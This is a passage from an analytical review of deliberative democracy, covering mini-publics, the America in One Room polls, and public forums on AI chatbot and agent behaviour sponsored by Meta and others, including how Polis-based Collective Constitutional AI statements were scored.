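Böker, in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, raises a problem that even a perfectly representative panel would have. She argues that political authority is never justified once and for all, and is legitimate only to the extent that the people under it can keep demanding reasons and challenging the answers. Mini-publics might help them do so, but usually a government, rather than citizens, decides whether to hold one, what question to ask, which experts to include and whether to act on the result.

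Governments can also use panels for purposes other than being challenged. Böker mentions gathering information, calming a dispute, and testing which policies officials can sell to the public and how. She cites a Danish citizens' jury on genetically modified organisms whose members thought that the agenda limited what they could say and that the choice of experts was biased. Some later felt that others were misinterpreting their final document, and they could do nothing about it.

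Yet she also describes a French conference on genetically modified food whose organizers intervened more than usual and still got a more critical panel than they wanted. She concludes that a critical attitude comes from the surrounding political culture and that no design can create it. This makes her theory difficult to test, because an obedient panel confirms the danger, and when a panel rebels she credits the culture. But design does affect how easily people can act on a critical attitude, for instance by letting them call their own witnesses.

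The three cases support her concern about who controls the question more than her fear of compliant citizens. Moon's critics complained that he had pressured the panel by stopping construction before it met, but the panel voted to resume construction. The vote went against his stated policy, as Aju Daily reported, but it also released him from an expensive campaign promise and let him say that the people had decided. In British Columbia, the assembly could recommend only a way of turning votes into seats, and the government set the threshold that its recommendation failed to meet.

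Ireland fits her account best. Some campaigners accused the government of setting up the assembly to postpone a decision. Years of marches and organizing kept abortion on the agenda, especially after the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, whom a hospital had refused a termination during a miscarriage. Without that pressure, the government could have shelved the recommendations, as governments have shelved many others.

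Böker suggests procedures for citizens to start mini-publics and set their agendas. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a similar system since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks the subjects for new assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations in public. Parliament still makes the final decision, but it can no longer prevent a discussion by not calling for one.

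### How people outside the panel react

None of these arguments can show whether the public accepts what a panel decides. Researchers mostly measure this perceived legitimacy with survey experiments. They describe a political decision to a large sample, randomly vary who made it and how, and ask respondents whether the process was fair or whether they would accept the result.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) finds that a decision can seem more legitimate when a mini-public is involved than when elected politicians decide alone. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary decision by representatives, using a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government adopted all of its recommendations and to lower support when the government adopted none.

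Suppose that adoption raises support by four points and refusal lowers it by four. Convening a panel then raises a government's expected support only if it expects to adopt the recommendations more than half the time. If refusal lowers support by eight points, the threshold rises to two-thirds. A government interested only in its popularity would therefore avoid asking panels about anything on which it might disagree with them, which is roughly the behaviour Böker worries about.

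People also care a good deal about getting their way. Pilet, Bol and colleagues surveyed representative samples in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023). Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a low opinion of political elites, the people such assemblies are meant to win back. But support also depended on whether respondents expected an assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) studied political procedures more generally and found, across many experiments, that people's willingness to accept an outcome depended far more on whether they liked it than on how the authorities had arrived at it.

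That makes it less likely that a panel will reconcile the losing side. Somebody who wanted the Shin-Kori reactors cancelled was unlikely to be persuaded by hearing that 471 people had thought about it carefully. Still, a panel might make the losers slightly more accepting of the result, which could matter on a closely fought issue.

*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger 2025) provides the strongest evidence about how much power people would give mini-publics. The researchers ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents compared hypothetical mini-publics whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People in all three countries found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them binding power. They also preferred large panels and recommendations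 backed by large majorities. South Korea's panel was larger than British Columbia's assembly but reached its recommendation by a smaller majority, and Moon's promise to follow a 60 percent majority was the kind of commitment that respondents were wary of.

This reluctance is close to Lafont's position, but it does not prove her right. Most people could be mistaken about how much power a panel should have, just as they could be about foreign aid. But it would be awkward for defenders of binding panels to impose them on a public that does not want them, and Landemore's requirement that the public first approve the system would be hard to meet.

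Survey experiments probably overstate the effect of a real panel, because every respondent reads about the panel. If a panel raises acceptance by five points among people who know about it, and 40 percent of the public knows, the overall gain is two points. Respondents also have no stake in most of the decisions they read about. They do not hear opponents attack the panel's sampling, briefing materials or cost, as voters would in a real campaign.

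France is a real case of officials disappointing a panel. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. Of the 149 proposals, he rejected some at once and weakened many others. In February 2021 the members rated the government's response at 3.3 out of 10 on average. They were judging how their own work had been treated, so their anger is weak evidence of how the wider public reacted. Moon's promise had been much easier to keep, because he had asked his panel one question with two possible answers.

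## America in One Room: polarization and how long the changes last

South Korea's panel ended with almost the same balance between the two sides as it had at the start. By contrast, at America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, describes the event as a test of whether representative citizens could deliberate productively despite intense polarization.

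NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited the 523 participants, all registered voters, from a standing panel that represents the national population. Another 844 panel members served as a comparison group. They answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but did not attend. Over a long weekend, participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They questioned opposing experts and could send queries to neutral fact-checkers. Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

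### The 26 most divisive proposals

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, set two conditions for calling a proposal extremely polarized. At least 15 percent of one party had to start at 0 on the 0-to-10 scale, and at least 15 percent of the other had to start at 10. In each party, most of the members who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as that party's extreme group. Of the 47 proposals, 26 met both conditions.

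The article reports that the two parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though its published averages show this on 23. It counts 19 of the movements as statistically significant. These include a proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, on which Republicans moved from opposition to support but the gap between the parties did not shrink significantly.

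The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for each newborn child fell from 62 to 21 percent. The table gives average ratings for these and some other proposals, including several whose ratings hardly changed.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Change in gap |
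|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 | −1.8 |
| Bond for each newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| Minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | −0.5 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
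| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.2 |
| Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.4 |

Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three-quarters of it remained. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

### Moving in the same direction

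Some theories predict that such discussions will drive partisans further apart, because groups drift towards extremes or because people argue harder for their own side when challenged. Fishkin and colleagues expected the opposite. They thought most partisans had heard only their own side's arguments, and that people who must explain their views to others, and expect those views to matter, try to get things right instead of defending their side.

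On 17 of the 23 proposals where the gap between the parties shrank, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, and one moved further than the other. On the other six, the averages moved towards each other, but never by a significant amount on both sides. Participants seem to have reassessed the proposals rather than compromised over them. For example, Democrats worried about the cost of new programmes and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different economies.

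When both parties' averages move toward the same end of the scale, some narrowing is arithmetic, because the party nearer that end has less room to move. Average support for the newborn bond, for example, fell from 6.82 to 3.51 among Democrats and from 2.68 to 1.35 among Republicans. Each party lost about half of its initial support, which was enough to cut the gap between them by about half. This could happen if participants only learned something unattractive about the bond, without coming to see the other party's point of view.

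A slanted briefing could also move both parties the same way. Opinion moved left on immigration and right on economic policy, so the organizers cannot have pushed everything in one ideological direction. The materials on individual topics could still have been slanted, since the immigration panel could have leaned left and the economics panel right.

### What the comparison group rules out

The comparison group's opinions on these proposals hardly changed, so national news and the effect of answering the same questionnaire twice cannot be the main explanations. After the researchers subtracted the comparison group's small changes, the narrowing was significant on 20 proposals, compared with 19 before.

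However, the organizers did not randomly assign people to attend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared the two groups before the event. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points lower among participants, and participants were slightly more liberal (by a third of a point on a ten-point scale). The groups did not differ in whether they thought people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. This is some evidence that the organizers had not simply attracted open-minded people, but it does not settle the worry that participants were easier to persuade.

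Fishkin and colleagues report that partisans who began at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 proposals. Among Republicans who began with the strongest support for making undocumented immigrants leave, for instance, the average fell from 10 to 6.6. But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so even careless answers on the second questionnaire would make this group look more moderate. The comparison group should show the same effect, and participants moved significantly more than it did on every proposal. This effect therefore cannot explain the whole change, although it probably accounts for part of the 3.4-point drop.

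The design does least to rule out the possibility that participants wanted to please the organizers. They answered confidentially, and more than 90 percent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But they could have guessed from the name America in One Room that the organizers hoped people would get along. This matters most for questions about feelings. On a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the comparison group's ratings stayed the same. Part of the rise may be politeness at the end of a friendly weekend, though the later ratings were still cold.

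The researchers attribute the warming to contact on equal terms. It was greatest among people with the most extreme policy views, who the researchers suspect had been the most isolated from the other party. Ten Republicans who gave extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions went from 5 to 29. But people who start at 5 have little room to fall, and ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

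### Ten months later

NORC surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign. The researchers combined each person's answers to the 26 questions into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* gives these averages for participants:

| Policy area | Before Dallas | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
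| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants had returned about 70 percent of the way to their original positions on immigration and about 85 percent on the economy and foreign policy. On the environment, they ended slightly to the right of where they began. Health care was the only issue on which the average stayed near where it was at the end of the weekend. The overall score was still a little more liberal than at the start, but the researchers write that the long-term effects "appear to wash out" when they compare participants with the people who stayed at home. Feelings about the other party also cooled again.

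### The effect on voting

In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the comparison group, Biden led by four points. Fishkin and colleagues call this difference a dramatic effect of the event.

The raw figures exaggerate it because participants included about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans from the start. If every partisan voted for their own party's candidate, that difference alone would add 8 points to Biden's lead. The researchers show that the differences between the groups stayed much the same from survey to survey. This rules out the explanation that Trump voters dropped out, but not the possibility that the groups differed from the start.

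They then made a more careful comparison, using only the comparison group to work out how initial opinions, party, feelings about the candidates and demographics predicted a person's vote, and applying the result to the participants. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those who had begun with a policy score between 3 and 5 were more likely to choose Biden than predicted. This adjustment removes much of the initial difference, so the event probably did have some effect on people in that range.

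The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came through changed opinions. If attending moves a person's policy score *a* points to the left, and each point makes her *b* percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, then the effect through her opinions is *a* × *b*. For example, if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 7, the effect is about 2 percentage points, which is also the researchers' estimate for the whole sample. For people whose scores started between 3 and 5, the estimate is about 6 points. These effects are respectable for one weekend, but far smaller than the 24-point gap between the two groups' leads.

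The multiplication gives a causal effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both the opinion and the vote. A Republican who was already tiring of his party might, for that reason, have both moved left in Dallas and voted for Biden a year later.

It is also odd that a change of opinion would affect votes in October if most of it had disappeared by July. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely than the comparison group, were more confident that their opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. These changes helped explain whether people intended to vote, but had no significant effect on whether they chose Biden. The researchers also treat the shift in a person's policy score as a sign of how deeply she deliberated. But the measure depends on the direction of the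 shift, so someone who thought hard and moved right counts as the opposite of someone who thought hard and moved left. It therefore cannot separate becoming more engaged from becoming more liberal.

The results were similar when the researchers limited the analysis to people whose turnout they could verify. Records can confirm that someone voted but not for whom, so the evidence about votes for Biden still depends on what people said.

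### Climate, democratic reform and later events

The next event, on climate and energy, took place online in late summer 2021. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by the same five researchers as the follow-up study, reports on 962 participants and a comparison group of 661. Software replaced the human moderators. It gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted quiet members to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil, and asked the group to vote on whether it had discussed a proposal enough. Participants rated the software at least as highly as participants in other polls had rated human moderators.

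Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for ending the use of oil and natural gas. Only nine questions met the Dallas definition of extreme polarization, so the researchers relaxed the definition and studied 27. Of these, 22 changed significantly compared with the group that did not deliberate. That group's scores also moved at the extremes, which the researchers attributed to extreme answers falling back towards the average.

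The follow-up, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, offers better evidence about voting than the Biden figures. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10 percent more likely than non-participants to want Democrats to control Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, participants were 23 percent less likely to want this. The pattern did not appear for crime or threats to democracy, which the groups had not discussed. A surplus of liberals at the event would not easily explain effects in both directions on climate and none on the other issues. However, deliberation may have changed who considered climate important, so the participants and non-participants in each comparison may not be quite alike.

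An event on democratic reform followed in 2023. Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant shifts towards agreement between the parties on subjects such as access to voting, election administration and the Supreme Court. In July 2024 more than 400 first-time voters took part in a youth version, and Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* uses two later surveys to study how their opinions lasted. Another event was limited to a single state, and Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* also reports reduced polarization. The 2023 and Pennsylvania announcements both come from Stanford, which helped run the events. Stanford's lab was also a partner in a gathering before the 2026 midterm elections, where the organizers asked participants to deliberate, not debate,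 according to Stanford FSI's *NextGen Roundtable*.

### Which answer is the considered one

A Republican might support making undocumented immigrants leave in August 2019, have doubts in September and support it again the following July. Fishkin's method treats her September answer as her considered opinion. In the follow-up article, he and his colleagues argue that this drift doesn't make a deliberative poll less useful for consulting the public, because a government wants to know what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and participants return to their usual friends and news sources.

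This is right if people went back because they forgot. A juror who has forgotten the evidence a year after the trial has not discovered that the verdict was wrong. But participants may also have gone back because they were no longer influenced by the approval of a friendly group in Dallas, in which case the second answer was the distorted one. Or they may have learned something new. The United States experienced a pandemic and a sudden recession between September 2019 and July 2020, and it would be strange to insist that someone's opinion on economic policy was more considered before these events than after.

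The three possibilities lead to different predictions. If people forgot the arguments, those who still remembered them should have drifted less, and a short reminder should return the others to the opinions they held in Dallas. If people had been conforming, a reminder should do little. Researchers could also show people their answers from Dallas and ask which they now consider better informed. This matters for any form of idealization, because the actual person would be judging her supposedly improved self. If she says, "I had thought about it properly then," there is good reason to treat her earlier opinion as the considered one, even though she no longer holds it.

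Without such tests, the answer participants gave in Dallas is still the better guide to what people think after hearing both sides, because they had just heard them. But a government that followed the poll ten months later would be acting on opinions that the participants had largely given up. Many of them would then be in much the same position as the outsiders in Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference.

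### Bringing deliberation to everyone

The drift also supports the broader criticism that these results depend on conditions ordinary politics lacks. Campaigns don't supply balanced booklets, and most people don't spend four days in a hotel with members of the other party. Larry Bartels, who calculated how informed Americans would vote, and Christopher Achen argue that voting mostly expresses social loyalties. They call the idea of voters choosing policies on their merits part of a "folk theory" of democracy. Gastil (2018) observes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that only a handful of deliberative reforms have had a lasting impact.

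Fishkin and his colleagues accept much of this description of ordinary politics. They reply that the Dallas event shows what voters are capable of, so the fault lies in the conditions, and governments should make better conditions more widely available. Deliberation Day, a proposed national holiday, would do this through local meetings a few weeks before an election, so the effects would have little time to fade. Candidates might then have to appeal to people who had just heard the other side's arguments. Fishkin and his colleagues concede that meeting in person on this scale would be a massive undertaking, and see software as a cheaper way to run it.

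The climate event had 104 groups. If 150 million Americans deliberated in groups of ten, the software would have to run 15 million. The researchers believe it can in theory handle any number, and they say participants in mass deliberation need not be a random sample if an algorithm puts people with different views in each group. But the algorithm can only mix the people who turn up. If keen partisans volunteer and everyone else stays at home, participation will grow while the groups become less like the country. Rational ignorance would also return, because the deliberative poll overcomes it by giving each of a few hundred people a noticeable voice, which nobody has among 150 million. Paying participants, as in the original plan for Deliberation Day, would help, but every 100 dollars per person would cost 15 billion dollars in total.

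Some theorists doubt that deliberation belongs in elections. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Dennis Thompson favours deliberation about elections, such as British Columbia's assembly on its voting system, but not within them, because competition for power interferes. The briefing booklet shows why he might be right. In Dallas, an advisory committee with varied views could approve it quietly because little depended on it. If half the electorate were to read the same booklet three weeks before choosing a president, both parties would fight over its wording, and whoever made the final decision on its contents would have more power over the election than any newspaper.

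## Deliberative forums on how AI should behave

Meta has sponsored deliberative polls about its own products since 2022. The first was about bullying in virtual reality, and Goyal and colleagues later used its data to measure opinion mixing. In October 2023 Meta sponsored a poll on AI chatbots, and it has since sponsored forums on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and on glasses with built-in AI. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs these events online, with an automated moderator like the one at the American climate forum.

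### The chatbot forum of 2023

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, and a third said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of those interested, and 39 percent attended. Another 1,502 were assigned to a comparison group, and 1,108 of them completed both surveys.

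This comparison is better than the one in Dallas because everyone in both groups had expressed interest. But neither group includes the two-thirds of interviewees who were not interested. Weighting the results by characteristics such as age and education does not remove this self-selection, and fewer than one in ten interviewees took part. Chang and colleagues nevertheless say that the weighted results generalize to each country's population.

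Participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the change in their average rating minus the change in the comparison group's. Bold marks differences that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| A chatbot should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | **−1.15** | −0.46 | **−0.49** | **−0.60** |
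| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | **0.57** | 0.33 | **0.99** | **0.51** |
| Rely mainly on the user's national organizations for information | 0.30 | **1.01** | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Help with a user's relationships without the other person knowing | **−0.73** | **0.45** | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Help with a user's relationships only if the other person knows | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
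| Cite local media and national guidance even against its maker's values | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The clearest shift was on consent. Before deliberating, 44 percent of the Americans favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and 36 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 34 percent favoured it and 52 percent opposed it. The comparison group also became less favourable, so only about three-fifths of the fall in the American average is attributable to the event.

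The last two rows of the table are among the most stable results. Opinion on romance with chatbots was also fairly steady. In each country, 68 to 78 percent initially wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, and 73 to 78 percent did at the end.

The German estimates are the least reliable. The largest, 1.01, combines a rise of about half a point in participants' average rating with a fall of about half a point in the comparison group's. On secret help with relationships, German participants moved slightly against the proposal, and the estimate is positive only because the comparison group moved further against it. The two German groups had also differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event.

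Deliberation did not remove the effects of wording, either. At the end, 64 percent of the Brazilians agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they want within the law. Only 38 percent agreed that informed users should be able to use them in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Romance with a chatbot is legal, so at least 26 percent seem to have supported the general freedom but not this use of it. A company could cite results from the same weekend to defend either policy.

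### Agents and glasses

In October 2024 Meta sponsored a second AI forum, with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a comparison group of 1,033 people. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided that users can see and control this. It also reports that they preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones.

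The forum on AI agents in November 2025 was the first to involve several companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages, so readers cannot tell which of these preferences participants already held before the forum.

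Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports figures for the 319 American participants in the glasses forum, which took place the same month. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules on AI glasses rose from 63 to 80 percent, and support for having no rules in public places fell from 36 to 24 percent. Support for letting companies decide how people use the glasses in public hardly changed, at 23 percent before the forum and 24 percent after. Changes in the comparison group have not been subtracted from these figures.

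Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59 to 68 percent, but the average rating did not change significantly. The share answering "don't know" fell by nine points, so the rise may come more from undecided people forming an opinion than from people changing theirs, as with the undecided South Koreans.

### Who chose the questions, and what Meta did with the answers

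Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. In its general account of the forums, Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. It also says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. BIT, a behavioural-science consultancy, says it "designed and delivered" the 2023 event. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, but a committee can check that the arguments about each proposal are balanced without asking why other proposals are missing.

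The 36 proposals all concerned how a chatbot should behave towards the person using it. None addressed whether a company should train its models on people's posts, how much testing a model needs before release, or whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release. Sharing sponsorship among six companies reduces each one's influence over the agenda, but it does less to bring in questions that all six would prefer to avoid, such as whether some kinds of agent should be sold.

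The method can also be used for a different agenda. In October 2025, a month before the agents forum, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on what governments should require of companies for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They considered proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

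There is little public record of Meta acting on the results. In its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, the company names one product change. After the forum on bullying, it added "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools available to people who build public spaces in its virtual world. It names no change in its summaries of the 2024 forum and the agents forum. Meta (2024) said that input from the 2023 chatbot forum had been "important in shaping" its work. The company says that implementation can take a long time because the forums often address long-term questions. That explanation is reasonable, but long delays make it hard for outsiders to tell whether Meta is implementing the results slowly or not at all.

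### Collecting statements instead

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI systems behave. Some teams arranged short online discussions, and others tried to derive rules from people's accounts of their values. OpenAI then set up its own team to continue the work. In August 2025, the company reported that it had asked about 1,000 people to judge its models' responses, and had revised parts of its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, where their judgements differed from it.

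The other experiment was Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes it as gathering 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. But the participants never met or worked on a text together. Each used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

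Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. It can then score each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying those shares together. Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the voters and group B the other 20 percent:

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement 1** | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
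| **Statement 2** | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

Statement 2 ranks higher although fewer people agree with it, because the method favors agreement across groups, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. Anthropic's staff merged and reworded the highest-ranked statements and trained a small model on the resulting principles. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

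The scores measure which raw opinions people already share. Voters in Polis receive no briefing, hear no experts and need not consider the strongest case against a statement before agreeing with it. Before the weekend, more American participants supported than opposed using past conversations without telling the user, but afterwards a majority opposed it. No way of grouping votes cast before the weekend could have revealed the later opinion, because participants had not formed it yet.

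Deliberation and voting on statements would often give similar answers. Most of the differences between participants and the comparison group in 2023 were not significant, and on such questions a vote might do nearly as well at far lower cost. Voting also produces sentences that a developer can put straight into a constitution, whereas someone has to translate a rating of 7.5 out of 10 into a rule. But developers cannot know which questions have stable answers without some deliberation to compare the votes with. Broad statements are a particular problem because people of every outlook may agree that AI should protect privacy and that it should be as helpful as possible, and their votes will not show what they want when a chatbot has to trade some of one for the other.

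### Engaged California

California combines both approaches in its deliberation on AI and jobs. The state programme running it, Engaged California, had previously dealt with wildfire recovery and government operations. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) describes two planned phases. In the first, anyone in the state could answer questions about AI at work and suggest what the government should do. In the second, a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss the suggestions in live forums.

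The open survey ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, after which small groups began to meet, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The programme promised to publish a report later in the year, so in July the state had no findings to respond to yet. In *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the California Office of Data and Innovation promised that responses would "help shape what the state does next", a vague commitment and a much weaker one than the South Korean government's promise to follow its panel.

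The first phase measures the raw opinion of people who chose to take part, and self-selection could badly distort the results on this subject. According to an opinion article in the Miami Herald, half of Bay Area residents say AI has reshaped their careers, while majorities elsewhere in California say it has not affected their jobs. If Bay Area residents were twice as likely as others to answer, the survey would make AI's effects look more widespread than they are. The discussion groups could correct this if the organizers recruit them well.

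The article argues that deliberation makes people face choices that a standard survey hides by averaging answers, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining. The open phase has one advantage over Meta's forums, which is that residents can suggest ideas for the agenda themselves. But the state decides which suggestions the groups discuss, and the public will be able to judge that choice only if the report lists those it left out.

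### What a forum can settle

Forums are best suited to questions that depend mainly on what people want and are willing to give up, such as whether a chatbot should remember conversations by default. A default can be changed, most of the people it affects are users, and the main disagreement is about how much privacy to trade for convenience. Participants need to know what the company would do with the conversations, but they don't need to understand how a language model works.

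A shared preference may still not produce a single rule. At the end of the 2023 forum, 65 percent of the Brazilians but only 32 percent of the Germans favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalize responses. Weighting all four countries equally gives an average of almost exactly 50 percent, which describes none of them very well. Chang and colleagues rightly treat the event as four separate deliberations. Meta could set a different default in each country, but where a model has to behave the same way everywhere, someone has to decide how much each country's opinion counts.

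Technical risk is a much worse subject for a vote. Participants in the agents forum wanted people to approve important actions, which is good evidence that this safeguard would reassure them. Researchers have to find out by experiment how well it would protect them, because that depends on how often busy users approve things without reading and how easily a criminal could make an agent describe a payment misleadingly. Participants can reasonably decide how much risk of a mistaken payment to accept for the time an agent saves, but if the briefing booklet misstates that risk, even a considered choice will be based on false information.

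It is also hard for forums to account for effects on people outside the sample. YouGov recruited only adults in 2023, though teenagers use chatbots too and may be more affected by rules on romantic conversations. A deliberating group can consider absent people, as participants in the glasses forum did when they worried about recording bystanders who might not want it. But bystanders are ordinary members of the public, whom the sample included. Workers abroad whose jobs depend on decisions in California were not represented, and a Californian majority has no special authority to decide what those workers should put up with.

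### Whether sponsorship spoils the result

A company that sponsors a forum can choose a subject on which it would accept any likely answer. It can also choose when to ask, which countries to include and which findings to publicize. Meta presented the 2024 results as support for "a vision for personalized AI", which was its own commercial plan. The company may also benefit from the event whatever participants recommend. In all ten national samples that Stanford lists for 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during the forum, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits, or the briefing may have been too favorable to AI. These figures are not adjusted for any change in the comparison groups.

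The sponsors' best defence is openness. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, writes that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. The long tables in Stanford's reports include results that are inconvenient for a company that wants to use people's data. Readers can also use the tables to correct the reports. Chang and colleagues write that 16 percent of the Spanish participants changed their minds about whether chatbots should be humanlike, but 16 points is only the net change. Stanford's 2026 report says that favourable views of AI's impact among American participants fell by 9.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 forums, but its own figures show a fall of 7.2 points.

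This is a good answer to the suspicion that Meta invented or hid the numbers, but it would be better if more of the analysis came from people who were not involved in the events. The study of opinion mixing, for example, shares an author, Lodewijk Gelauff, with Stanford's report on the 2023 forum. Publication also cannot make up for a narrow agenda, because reanalysis cannot show what participants would have said about questions they were not asked.

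The remedy is to let someone other than the company choose the questions. The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill to write Engaged California into law from 2027, would give the Legislature a role in selecting topics and let outside organizations contribute money only under restrictions on their participation. The bill has passed the State Assembly, according to democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*. Politicians can also keep awkward subjects off the list, as officials in Zeguo did, but California legislators would have less reason than Meta to avoid asking what Meta should not be allowed to do. A company could partly address the problem itself by letting participants or an outside body add proposals, and by publishing any it rejected.

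## Simulating deliberation with language models

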